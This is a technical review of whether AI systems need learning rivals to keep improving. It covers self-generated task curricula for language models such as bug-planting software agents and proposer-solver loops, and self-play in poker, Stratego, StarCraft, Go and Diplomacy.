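In all the cases with a known training method, a computer could check the results reliably and with little computation. An Atari game computes a score, simple arithmetic confirms a method for multiplying matrices, and Lean checks proofs. The systems also had plenty to practise on. AlphaProof had 80 million problems and could get more variants whenever it was stuck, though keeping problems at the right difficulty is also a challenge.

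AlphaProof's results suggest how much the supply of problems may matter. With training on variants, it solved 75.7 per cent of past Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6 per cent in algebra, but only 20.3 per cent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The translator that supplied its practice problems was also weakest in combinatorics, where it correctly translated 33.3 per cent of Olympiad test problems, compared with 76.9 per cent in number theory and 81.3 per cent in algebra. Poor practice problems may have held AlphaProof back, although combinatorics could simply be harder to express and prove in Lean.

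Competition problems also use a fixed set of mathematical ideas, whereas research mathematicians invent new ones. Lean can check a proof about a new concept, but not whether the concept is worth studying. Hubert and colleagues consider it an open research question how to give AI a sense of what is interesting or beautiful in mathematics.

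## Can tasks keep getting harder without a rival learner?

AlphaProof could always get new problems near the limit of its ability, although no rival was setting them. Researchers have since tried many ways to keep a language model's tasks hard enough, and their experiments show that models learn more when the tasks change as the models improve. Rewarding the task setter for the model's failures seems to matter much less. A contest with no outside source of facts or checks tends to stall.

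### Why difficulty has to track ability

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and gets a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group, so the model learns nothing from the task if all eight succeed or all eight fail.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all eight succeed with probability p⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. The chance of eight identical results is therefore

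p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

For a task that the model solves 1 per cent of the time, the share of wasted groups is 0.01⁸ + 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent. For a task that it solves half the time, the share is 2 × 0.5⁸, which is less than 1 per cent.

| Solve rate | Groups with eight identical results |
|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% |
| 25% or 75% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.8% |

A task that the model nearly always solves is as useless as one it nearly always fails, so any fixed task is useful only for a while. As the model gets better at it, the share of wasted groups falls from 92 per cent to under 1 per cent, then rises back to 92 per cent.

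Making more attempts helps, but it takes a lot of compute. *Explorer-Zero* gives the same formula for groups of any size and shows that the number of attempts must grow roughly in proportion to 1/p as tasks get harder and the solve rate p falls. At a solve rate of 1 per cent, a group needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

Partial credit is another option. In Explorer-Zero, the proposer marks intermediate steps in each task, and the solver earns part of the reward for reaching them. Two failed attempts can then get different scores, so the model can learn from a task it has never completed. By the end of training, about 22 per cent of attempts received no reward, compared with 39 per cent without partial credit.

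Matching tasks to the model's ability doesn't require a rival learner. A simple program can record how often the model solves each task and pick those it solves about half the time. But the program can only pick from existing tasks, so something has to write new ones once the model has mastered those.

### A model that plants its own bugs

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a single model with 32 billion weights plant bugs in real software projects and then repair them. The model received ready-to-run copies of the projects, but no list of known bugs and no instructions for running the tests.

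As the injector, the model works out how to test a project. It then creates a bug by removing code or undoing some past changes, and weakens the project's tests so that they miss it. Automatic checks confirm, among other things, that tests that used to pass now fail and that every file the injector changed contributes to the bug. As the solver, the same model is given the tests that the injector removed or weakened and tries to make the code pass them. If a repair fails, the resulting code can become a new bug.

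The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

−1, if the bug fails the automatic checks

−0.8, if s is exactly 0 or exactly 1

1 − 1.8s, if s is between 0 and 1

Wei and colleagues adapted this rule from Absolute Zero, so the injector is the same kind of part-time rival as that system's proposer.

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the more complex SWE-Bench Pro. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained another copy on the same projects with problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher than this copy throughout training, even though both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and it had not practised on such descriptions.

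In the most relevant comparison, a copy that only repaired bugs from earlier self-play runs did worse than the full system. Its bugs came from the same source but didn't change as it learned. Wei and colleagues conclude that the supply of bugs has to keep evolving. However, this copy also got no practice planting bugs, which involves finding the tests and understanding how a project fits together. A copy trained only to plant bugs got worse at repairs, but planting bugs may help when combined with repairing them.

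In another experiment, Wei and colleagues removed the rivalry by giving the injector +1 for any bug that passed the automatic checks and −1 for any that didn't, whether or not the solver could repair it. The model did almost as well as before. They suggest that a single, noisy solve rate gives the injector very little information about what makes a bug hard. The injector still changed during training because it shared its weights with the solver. A changing supply of bugs seems to have helped, but rewarding the injector for the solver's failures added almost nothing. Absolute Zero likewise lost only 1.4 points when its proposer received no reward.

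The injector's instructions made a clearer difference. When simply prompted for bugs, the injector tended to make trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned least from them. Removing large pieces of code worked better, and mixing in changes from the project's real history worked best.

### A learning opponent against a fixed one

In a game, a researcher can replace the learning opponent with a fixed one and change almost nothing else. DeepMind did not report this experiment for AlphaGo Zero, but *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports it for language models. The models played noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game, and earned reward only for the result. The researchers then tested them on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science.

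Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, raised its average score on eight sets of questions from 34.0 to 44.5 by playing games against itself. Another copy reached 39.7 by imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model. The gain from imitation was more than half as large as the gain from self-play, but self-play did better on all eight sets.

The fixed opponents were much less useful. Training against random moves made performance collapse. Training against either of two fixed language models, Mistral Small 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. The copy trained against Gemini won none of its games early in training and 62.5 per cent by step 384. The self-play model kept winning 50 to 52 per cent of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

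Liu and colleagues think the model learned to exploit the fixed opponent's habits instead of learning to reason better. By the end, a shortage of wins or losses can't have been the problem, because a player who wins 62.5 per cent of its games, leaving draws aside, gets eight identical results only about 2 per cent of the time. Training may have lacked variety, which a large collection of fixed opponents with different habits could provide without a rival that learns. Liu and colleagues didn't report a run with such a collection.

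It's also unclear how much of the improvement in mathematics came from competition. ViGaL, another 2025 project, trained a model by reinforcement learning on visual and spatial games with no other learner, and that model also got better at mathematics without practising it. So the opponent may matter less than the practice in working through a problem step by step.

Qwen models are also unusually easy to improve. Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that some of them get better at mathematics even when the training rewards are spurious, perhaps because training makes them use their existing reasoning habits more often. Liu and colleagues reply that training against random opponents didn't help, even though it also produces largely random rewards. Their results outside the Qwen family were mixed. Octothinker-8B-Base rose from 25.8 to 33.8, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose only from 23.9 to 25.9,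 and imitation alone took it to 25.0.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, had trouble reproducing the gains when they ran SPIRAL's official code on the same small Qwen model. On AMC-23, a set of 40 American competition problems, the trained model scored 45 per cent and the untrained one 50 per cent, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent. The five-point drop is only two problems, so it isn't good evidence that self-play did harm, but the original gain looks less dependable.

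Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding wins alone also strengthens rules of thumb that are useless outside the game, such as "King beats Queen". They still trained the model on games, but had GPT-4 rate its reasoning during play and gave more weight to games in which it used general methods, such as listing cases and calculating expected values. With this change, the model scored 60 per cent on AMC-23.

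### What happens when the task setter stops learning

Researchers have run similar tests on proposer-solver systems by freezing the proposer. In *Search Self-play*, where the model uses a search engine to answer questions, a solver with a frozen proposer soon answered about 90 per cent of the practice questions correctly. Its scores on two sets of unseen questions rose and then fell. When the proposer learned too, the solver's success rate on the practice questions eventually dipped because the questions had become harder, but its scores on the unseen questions held up.

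In *OpenSIR*, Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with a model that writes and solves mathematics problems. Their proposer, called the teacher, gets the most reward for problems to which the solver gives a consistent answer about 70 per cent of the time. It gets extra reward for problems with long solutions or unfamiliar topics. When they froze the teacher, the difficulty became erratic, and the average solve rate varied by about 17 points instead of 4.

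SPADE's task designer writes small games as programs and earns more reward the more a hint improves the agent's score. If a hint helps a lot, the game is probably hard but not impossible. The designer also earns reward for games that the agent wins about half the time. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an agent on a fixed set of games that GPT-5.5, a stronger model, had written in advance.

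| System and tests | Before training | Fixed task setter | Learning task setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Search Self-play*, seven sets of questions | 41.5 | 44.2 | 49.5 |
| *OpenSIR*, seven mathematics tests | 25.6 | 25.9 | 29.6 |
| *SPADE*, eight reasoning and coding tests | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

The task setter that learned did better each time. But a frozen task setter can't adapt to the solver or compete with it, so these comparisons don't show which of the two matters. SPADE's fixed set also came from a different model, and its designer had no record of earlier games to build on.

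SPADE includes a more informative comparison between two ways of rewarding a designer that learns. In the alternative version, the designer earned reward when the agent scored far above or below its recent average on a game, so unusually easy games could earn as much as unusually hard ones. The agent still reached 55.9, achieving about 70 per cent of the full gain. Like the bug-planting experiment, this suggests that a task setter can be useful without being consistently rewarded for making the solver fail.

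Tasks can adapt even when the task setter doesn't learn. Liu and colleagues also trained agents on RLVE, a set of 400 hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty. RLVE raised their smallest model's average score from 38.9 to 42.5, while SPADE raised it to 44.1. RLVE raised their largest model's average from 50.2 to 53.0, while SPADE raised it to 58.3. RLVE's gain was therefore about two thirds of SPADE's for the smallest model but only about a third for the largest. A stronger model may need new kinds of tasks as well as harder versions of the old ones.

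### Why closed loops run dry

If a learning rival were enough, a model could improve indefinitely by setting itself harder problems. R-Zero (2025) is the best-known attempt to do this with no outside check. It trains two copies of a model, one to write problems and one to solve them. The system has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

R-Zero's developers reported large gains for base models, which have had little training beyond predicting text. Kwan and colleagues found that R-Zero helped much less with models that had already had further training. On their seven mathematics tests, it raised a small Llama model from 25.6 to 27.2 but lowered Qwen3-8B from 73.8 to 71.1. When people sorted 50 of R-Zero's problems by topic, most fell into a few categories.

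Absolute Zero, which checks its answers by running code, also lowered Qwen3-8B's score, to 71.8. A reliable check is therefore not enough to keep a model improving. Wei and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They imagine a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter. That person could learn every detail of the language but would never discover most of what real software projects contain.

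*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why loops without outside information stall. The model trains on its own questions and answers, so its factual errors build up. The proposer and solver also know the same things, so the proposer struggles to write questions that are new to the solver, and the questions become simpler and more repetitive.

Asking for harder problems can make the errors worse. OpenSIR also treats the most common answer as correct, and it normally gives no difficulty reward for problems on which fewer than half the answers agree. When Kwan and colleagues lowered this limit to 10 per cent, the problems became harder, but many of those that seemed hard were probably just faulty. The share of problems whose most common answer matched GPT-5's fell from 71 to 42 per cent, and the model's mathematics score fell from 29.6 to 26.0, almost back to where it started.

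Rewarding variety reduces the repetition. When Kwan and colleagues removed the reward for unfamiliar topics, the number of mathematical concepts in OpenSIR's problems fell from 5,914 to 3,328, and its score fell to 26.8. The full system raised the scores of two instruction-trained models by an average of 3.6 points, so a loop without outside checks can still help a well-trained model. But those scores also levelled off after extended training.

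Other systems have differed in how long they kept improving. *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer-solver system for search, gained little or nothing from its later rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a model for images and text that trained without outside data. Its average accuracy reached 56.6 per cent after five rounds and was still rising, but five rounds are too few to show that it could improve indefinitely.

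In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model practised geospatial reasoning on a fixed pool of questions. Its test accuracy rose from 63.2 per cent after the first round to 71.3 per cent after the sixth, by which time progress had slowed. When the researchers kept adding questions, the model kept improving, so the plateau seems to have come from the limited pool of questions rather than the training method.

### Bringing in something from outside

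SPICE adds a collection of 20,000 documents to the loop. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it, and the same model, acting as the solver, answers without seeing the passage. The proposer therefore has information that the solver lacks, and the correct answer doesn't depend on a vote. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver is right half the time.

Training with SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8 to 44.9, and SPICE scored higher than both R-Zero and Absolute Zero on all four models that Liu and colleagues tested. Both the proposer and the solver improved during training. A fixed solver's success rate fell from 55 to 35 per cent on questions from later proposers, while later solvers raised the success rate on a fixed proposer's questions from 55 to 85 per cent. The solver improved more slowly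 when the proposer was not trained.

Relying on documents makes it harder for SPICE to go beyond human data. People wrote most of this kind of text, and the solver earns reward for matching it. If a document is wrong, the training rewards the same mistake. SPICE doesn't need people to write questions or mark answers, but it still depends on what people already know. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) also depends on human knowledge, but less so. It adds a few human-written examples to R-Zero's loop and selects tasks of medium difficulty.

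SPADE also gives its designer documents, but uses them as inspiration for games whose code determines the score. Without the documents, the agent's average fell from 58.3 to 53.5, and the designer at one point produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. By Liu and colleagues' measure of variety, 100 games amounted to about 68 distinct ones with the documents and about 4 without. The designer repeated itself even though it was still learning, had its record of earlier games, and earned reward for games at the edge of the agent's ability.

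An environment can also supply material for new tasks. Explorer-Zero's proposer explores a simulated household, a simulated science laboratory or a set of apps, then carries out a task there. It describes the task to the solver, and the system judges the solver's result against the state the proposer reached. This guarantees that the task is possible and lets the system check the result without a human marker.

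On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps, an agent with 30 billion weights completed 25.2 per cent of tasks before training and 59.7 per cent afterwards. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks took it to 62.7 per cent. *Explorer-Zero* also reports the effect of each part of the method:

| How the agent trained | AppWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.2% | 7.0% |
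| Proposer invents tasks without exploring | 29.5% | 4.8% |
| Proposer explores and completes each task first | 45.8% | 24.7% |
| The same, with intermediate steps and partial credit | 59.7% | 42.9% |

The AppWorld agent was larger than the ScienceWorld one, so the columns aren't comparable. In both environments, the proposer learned throughout, but it helped little or not at all until it could explore. Its difficulty reward is highest for tasks that the solver completes half the time, so its reward rises when it makes easy tasks harder or hopeless ones easier. Self-generated tasks were also good preparation for human-written ones, and an agent that trained on both reached 69.2 per cent on AppWorld.

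The clearest example of competition failing without grounding comes from *Search Self-play*, where the proposer earns reward when the solver fails to answer its questions. Normally, the system removes wrong or unclear questions by checking that the solver can answer them when given the proposer's documents. Without this check, training raised the model's score only from 48.2 to 49.5 on general questions and from 36.5 to 36.7 on questions that required several steps. With the check, the scores rose to 60.0 and 41.6.

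Some flawed questions from the proposer could pass a simple version of the check. For example, after reading five biographies, it could ask who was born earliest. The answer is obvious from those five pages, but the question makes no sense when the solver can search an entire encyclopedia. Adding four unrelated documents to the check discouraged such questions, but adding seven confused the solver and lowered the scores again.

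### Older ways to raise the difficulty

Researchers were working on how to keep tasks getting harder before they tried it with language models. POET, which Uber's AI laboratory introduced in 2019, evolves obstacle courses for simulated walkers. It makes random changes to existing courses and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard. It also tries walkers on one another's courses, because a skill learned on one can help on another. The courses aren't rewarded when a walker falls, so they aren't rivals.

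PAIRED, from 2020, does use a rival but limits what it can gain. One learner designs environments, such as mazes, and two others try to solve them. The designer's reward is an estimate of regret, or how much better the agent could have done:

regret = second solver's score − first solver's score

The second solver is the designer's ally. If a maze is impossible, both solvers score zero and the designer gets no reward, so it has to find mazes that its ally can solve and the other solver can't yet. In SPADE, the same agent with a hint replaces the second solver. *SPADE* also describes later improvements to PAIRED that replay selected levels. A program can do this without a designer that learns, by bringing back the levels on which the learner seems to have the most left to gain.

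DeepMind's XLand, introduced in 2021, is a three-dimensional world in which software generates landscapes, objects and goals in an enormous number of combinations. Many of the original XLand games involved other players. A later agent, AdA, trained mostly alone in an expanded version, on tasks the training system chose to match its ability. It could learn unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as quickly as people do. But AdA's progress eventually levelled off too, and its designers had decided in advance what kinds of task the generator could produce.

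The best evidence in this older work that rivals can keep making tasks harder comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a team of hiders for staying out of sight and a team of seekers for spotting them, but gave no reward for using the boxes and ramps in the playing area. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place. Later, the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to reach a shelter, and the hiders began locking the boxes as well. Each team's discoveries gave the other a new problem, even though the rules stayed the same.

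For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents with no opponent and a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved objects around but didn't learn to use them as purposefully as the competing agents did. In this environment, competition produced useful behaviour that curiosity alone did not.

The difference was much smaller on new tasks. Baker and colleagues gave both kinds of agent five tests of skills such as counting, memory and building, and the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three. Curiosity is also a weak alternative, because it rewards anything unfamiliar, whether or not it is useful. A fairer test of whether agents need rivals would compare hide-and-seek with a task setter that assigns increasingly difficult structures to build.

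### Open problems and real users

Unsolved scientific problems do not have to be invented, and there is no prospect of running out of them, but they are hard to learn from. A model that fails every attempt at an open problem gets no signal from a pass-or-fail reward. One way to build up to a hard problem is to practice on variants of it, as AlphaProof does. Problems with a numerical score are easier to learn from, because a slightly faster algorithm or a slightly stronger material earns a slightly better score.

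Real users can also supply harder tasks as a system improves. Someone who trusts an assistant to fix a function may next ask it to build a whole program. The tasks get harder, but the user is not a rival because they want the assistant to succeed. However, user feedback is slower and less reliable than results from a test suite. Users may stop using the assistant without explaining why, or approve work whose faults appear months later. Unless the system can observe what happened afterwards, it is still learning from human opinions.

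AI companies don't seem to expect users or self-generated tasks to meet their needs soon. According to *SPADE*, major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments.

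## Do strategic domains such as poker and negotiation require opponents in training?

In poker, the opponent is part of the problem, because the value of a bet depends on how the other players respond, whereas for a theorem prover an opponent is one of several ways to get harder problems. The claim that going beyond human data requires competing agents is most plausible for games like poker, and most of the superhuman programs for these games have trained against versions of themselves. But one program became superhuman at a game of bluffing and hidden information without training against a rival, and some of the strongest programs trained by self-play have weaknesses that people can exploit.

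### Equilibrium and exploitability

A domain is strategic if the best action depends on what others do, and they can change what they do in response. One way to recognise such a domain is to check whether an agent's method could stop working once others know it. If a poker player announced that she bets only on strong cards, nobody would call her bets, whereas a proof is still valid after everyone has read it.

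Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and a learner faces a fixed opponent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The learner's average reward per round is

- 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for always playing rock
- 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for always playing paper
- 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 for always playing scissors

A learner that maximises its reward will therefore settle on paper. Paper is the best choice against this opponent, but an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

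Exploitability measures this danger. It is how much a strategy loses, compared with optimal play, to an opponent who knows it and responds as well as possible. In a fair two-player zero-sum game, optimal play earns zero on average, so the exploitability of a strategy π is

max over σ of u(σ, π)

where u(σ, π) is the average reward of an opponent who plays σ against π.

| Strategy | Reward against the fixed opponent | Exploitability |
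|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |
| Half rock, a quarter paper, a quarter scissors | 0 | 0.25 |
| A third of each | 0 | 0 |

If both players in rock-paper-scissors choose each option a third of the time, neither can gain by switching strategy, so they are at a Nash equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in the better seat. In rock-paper-scissors that player can't win on average either, but in a more complicated game opponents make mistakes, and the equilibrium player gains from them.

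A fixed opponent can't teach a learner to play this way, even if the opponent is perfect. Against an opponent that plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, every strategy earns zero on average, so the learner has no reason to prefer an even mixture to always playing rock. The learner can discover that always playing rock is a mistake only if something responds with paper.

### How naive self-play goes round in circles

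Self-play provides an opponent that responds, but in its simplest form it doesn't find the equilibrium either. Suppose a learner starts with rock and keeps switching to whatever beats its latest strategy. It moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version always beats the one before it, so its record looks like steady progress, but every version has an exploitability of 1.

An old remedy, called fictitious play, responds to the average of all past strategies instead of the latest one. If the learner has played rock too often, it plays paper until paper becomes too common, and then scissors. Its choice keeps changing, but the average approaches a third of each.

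Larger systems use other versions of this idea. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes many of them as two nested loops. The inner loop trains an agent against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop decides which opponents belong in the pool and how often the agent plays them. In plain self-play, the pool contains only the agent's current policy.

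### Poker

The leading poker programs learned through counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which is a form of self-play that keeps account of missed opportunities. The version that Brown and Sandholm used repeats four steps:

1. The program simulates a hand in which every player follows its current strategy.
2. It picks one player, goes back over that player's decisions, and works out how much better or worse each alternative would have done.
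3. It adds each difference to a running total for that action, called its regret.
4. It changes the player's strategy so that actions with higher regret become more likely.

The program can calculate the alternatives because it has access to every player's strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies it has used is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium.

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, used CFR to beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. In 2019 they presented Pluribus, which plays the six-player game and started by playing at random, learning without data from human games. Its main training took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

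Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. It was probably better than its opponents, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. Pluribus never adapted to its opponents, and the professionals in the first experiment had 12 days to look for a weakness. Its steady results suggest they didn't find one.

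Pluribus also searched ahead during play, and here too it needed opponents that could respond. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where one player secretly chooses first, a program choosing for that player might pick rock every time if it assumes the other player will choose each option a third of the time, because rock then looks as good as anything else. To prevent this kind of mistake, Brown and Sandholm let every simulated player choose among four ways of continuing the hand. One was the strategy from training, and the other three were versions of it that folded more often, called more often or raised more often. The four strategies stayed fixed during the search, but the simulated players could switch between them to punish unbalanced play, which was enough to make the search more balanced.

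### From DeepNash to Ataraxos

Stratego is a board game in which each player has 40 pieces and can't see the ranks of the opponent's pieces until they fight. Players have to bluff over hundreds of moves. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of 10⁵³⁵ possible game states.

DeepMind's DeepNash was the first program to reach expert level at Stratego. It learned from scratch by playing itself, with a method designed to move towards an equilibrium instead of adapting to its latest opponent. The method penalises the agent for moving too far from a reference strategy. Once play stabilises, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference. The Decoder reports that DeepNash won 97 per cent of its matches against other programs and 42 of 50 online games against people. DeepMind (2022) says this gave it an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest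 online Stratego platform.

Ataraxos, a newer program, is much stronger and was far cheaper to train. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at a few thousand dollars. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself and that a second network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces so the program can search through plausible positions. DeepNash needed about 34 times as many games, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026). Training made large changes to Ataraxos's strategy early on and smaller ones later, which was meant to keep it from cycling through the same strategies.

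The Ataraxos match archive records 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew the program's strategy was fixed and could look for weaknesses throughout the series, which makes the result more informative than that of an ordinary match. Still, one person playing 20 games can't look for weaknesses as thoroughly as a program trained to find them.

Straka and colleagues found that an even simpler method can work. They trained an agent to play Generals.io, an online game in which two players raise armies on a grid, see only the squares near their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. The agent learned without human games, playing only against its current self. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, it ranked first on the public two-player ladder in all ten weeks of a trial. It beat the two strongest human players,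 one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

So a large pool of past opponents isn't always necessary. But playing against an opponent didn't provide the whole curriculum. Early in training, the agent played almost at random and rarely found the enemy base, so it almost never won or lost. Straka and colleagues therefore used a fixed schedule to make the game learnable before relying on self-play. They started with the two bases only two to six squares apart and moved them further apart in stages, each time the agent could beat a random player in at least 60 per cent of test games.

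### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time, seemed to need much more. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's grandmaster level in 2019. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes its training. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players, and then it entered a league of learning agents with three roles:

- Main agents tried to beat everyone, and met the opponents they found difficult more often.
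- Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

An exploiter can be useful without being a good all-round player. It might learn a single surprise attack, which the main agent then has to learn to stop. According to *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), self-play alone wasn't enough to produce strong agents in this game.

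DeepMind ran ablations on AlphaStar, removing one part of the system at a time. Plain self-play produced agents that did well on average but were more likely to forget how to beat earlier strategies. Adding exploiters made the main agents stronger. Removing the human data made the agents much weaker, so AlphaStar is poor evidence that competition can replace human data.

Human data also helped AlphaStar's training opponents, called exploiters. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an independent attempt to rebuild the system, notes that the exploiters were repeatedly reset to the network trained on human games and quickly became competitive with the main agents from there. In the rebuild, one training period for the exploiters took more than ten days with AlphaStar's settings, so the developers had to design a different league.

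Brown and Sandholm observe that people learned to beat the StarCraft II program and OpenAI's Dota 2 program after gaining more experience against them. They suggest this may be because neither training method was guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium.

### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

The weakness of self-play is clearest in Go, where the programs were far stronger than any human. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program that was trained solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo and won more than 97 per cent of their games.

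This attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save its stones. The same trick works against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its self-play training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

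| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from known attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from known attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table includes more than one attacking program. The one with 91 per cent used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, while the others used variations on the ring. Ordinary KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move.

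The nine rounds are the most relevant to the competition claim, because this version of KataGo trained against a learning opponent dedicated to finding its weaknesses. It learned to beat each attacker it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defended program, still won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions, the same attacker won only 4 per cent. The training made KataGo harder to beat but didn't give it the general understanding of ring-shaped groups that an amateur can pick up from a short explanation.

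Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, since the vision transformer had it too. An opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions has the same blind spots, so neither side learns to punish the other's mistake. They suggest training against a varied population or using methods like DeepNash's, but they tested neither. In their experiments, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

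A defender of the competition claim could reply that KataGo needed more rivals, and more varied ones. That may be true, but it would mean that training like AlphaGo Zero's leaves out something important even in a competitive game.

A program may be exploitable even if nobody has found a way to beat it, because an attacker's success gives only a lower bound on exploitability. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes an attacker that learned to beat a chess program trained by self-play for 50,000 steps, but not one trained for 100,000 steps or more. The later program may have been sound, but the paper suggests that the attacker may instead have failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

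### Diplomacy and the conventions people share

In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium a player learns, because any of them is safe against any opponent. With more players, this guarantee disappears. In the Lemonade Stand Game, an example Brown and Sandholm use, several sellers each choose a place on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller chooses its place from a different equilibrium, they may end up next to each other.

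Copies of an agent that train together can settle on a shared convention. A player from outside the group won't know which convention they use, and may have learned a different one.

The board game Diplomacy has this difficulty on a much larger scale. Seven players each control a great power in pre-World War I Europe and move their armies and fleets simultaneously. They need one another's support to make progress, so they have to cooperate with people they may later attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

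*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes DORA, a program that learned without human data and became superhuman in a two-player zero-sum version of Diplomacy. In the full game, it played poorly with anyone but copies of itself. An earlier program had a milder form of the same problem. Self-play made it stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

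The remedy was to keep the learner close to human play. In the method behind Diplodocus, the program presented in the 2022 paper, the agent earns reward for doing well but pays a penalty for departing from a network trained to imitate people. If τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, Q(a) is its expected reward, and λ is the size of the penalty, the best policy chooses a with a probability proportional to

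τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose one order 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the less popular order is worth one point more. With λ = 1, the agent chooses the better order 40 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, it almost always does. When two orders are worth the same, the agent follows the human preference whatever the value of λ, and conventions matter most in these cases.

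Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants and ranked first and third. Later in 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which played the full game, including private negotiations in ordinary language. It learned to write messages by training on ones written by people, and in 40 online games it averaged more than double the human players' score.

Whether an agent needs human data seems to depend more on cooperation than on the number of players. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without any human data, but poker players don't need allies, and the rules forbid them to collude. In Diplomacy, an agent that plays with people has to know what they expect of it. Those expectations are part of its environment, and it can't learn them through self-play. Human data therefore describes part of the environment as well as providing examples to copy.

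### What kind of opponent does a learner need?

The claim that strategic skill requires opponents could mean that the environment must contain an opponent, that the opponent must learn, or that it must be a copy of the agent.

An agent clearly doesn't need a copy of itself to train against. AlphaStar trained against exploiters with different aims, and the Go results suggest that training only against a copy can be harmful.

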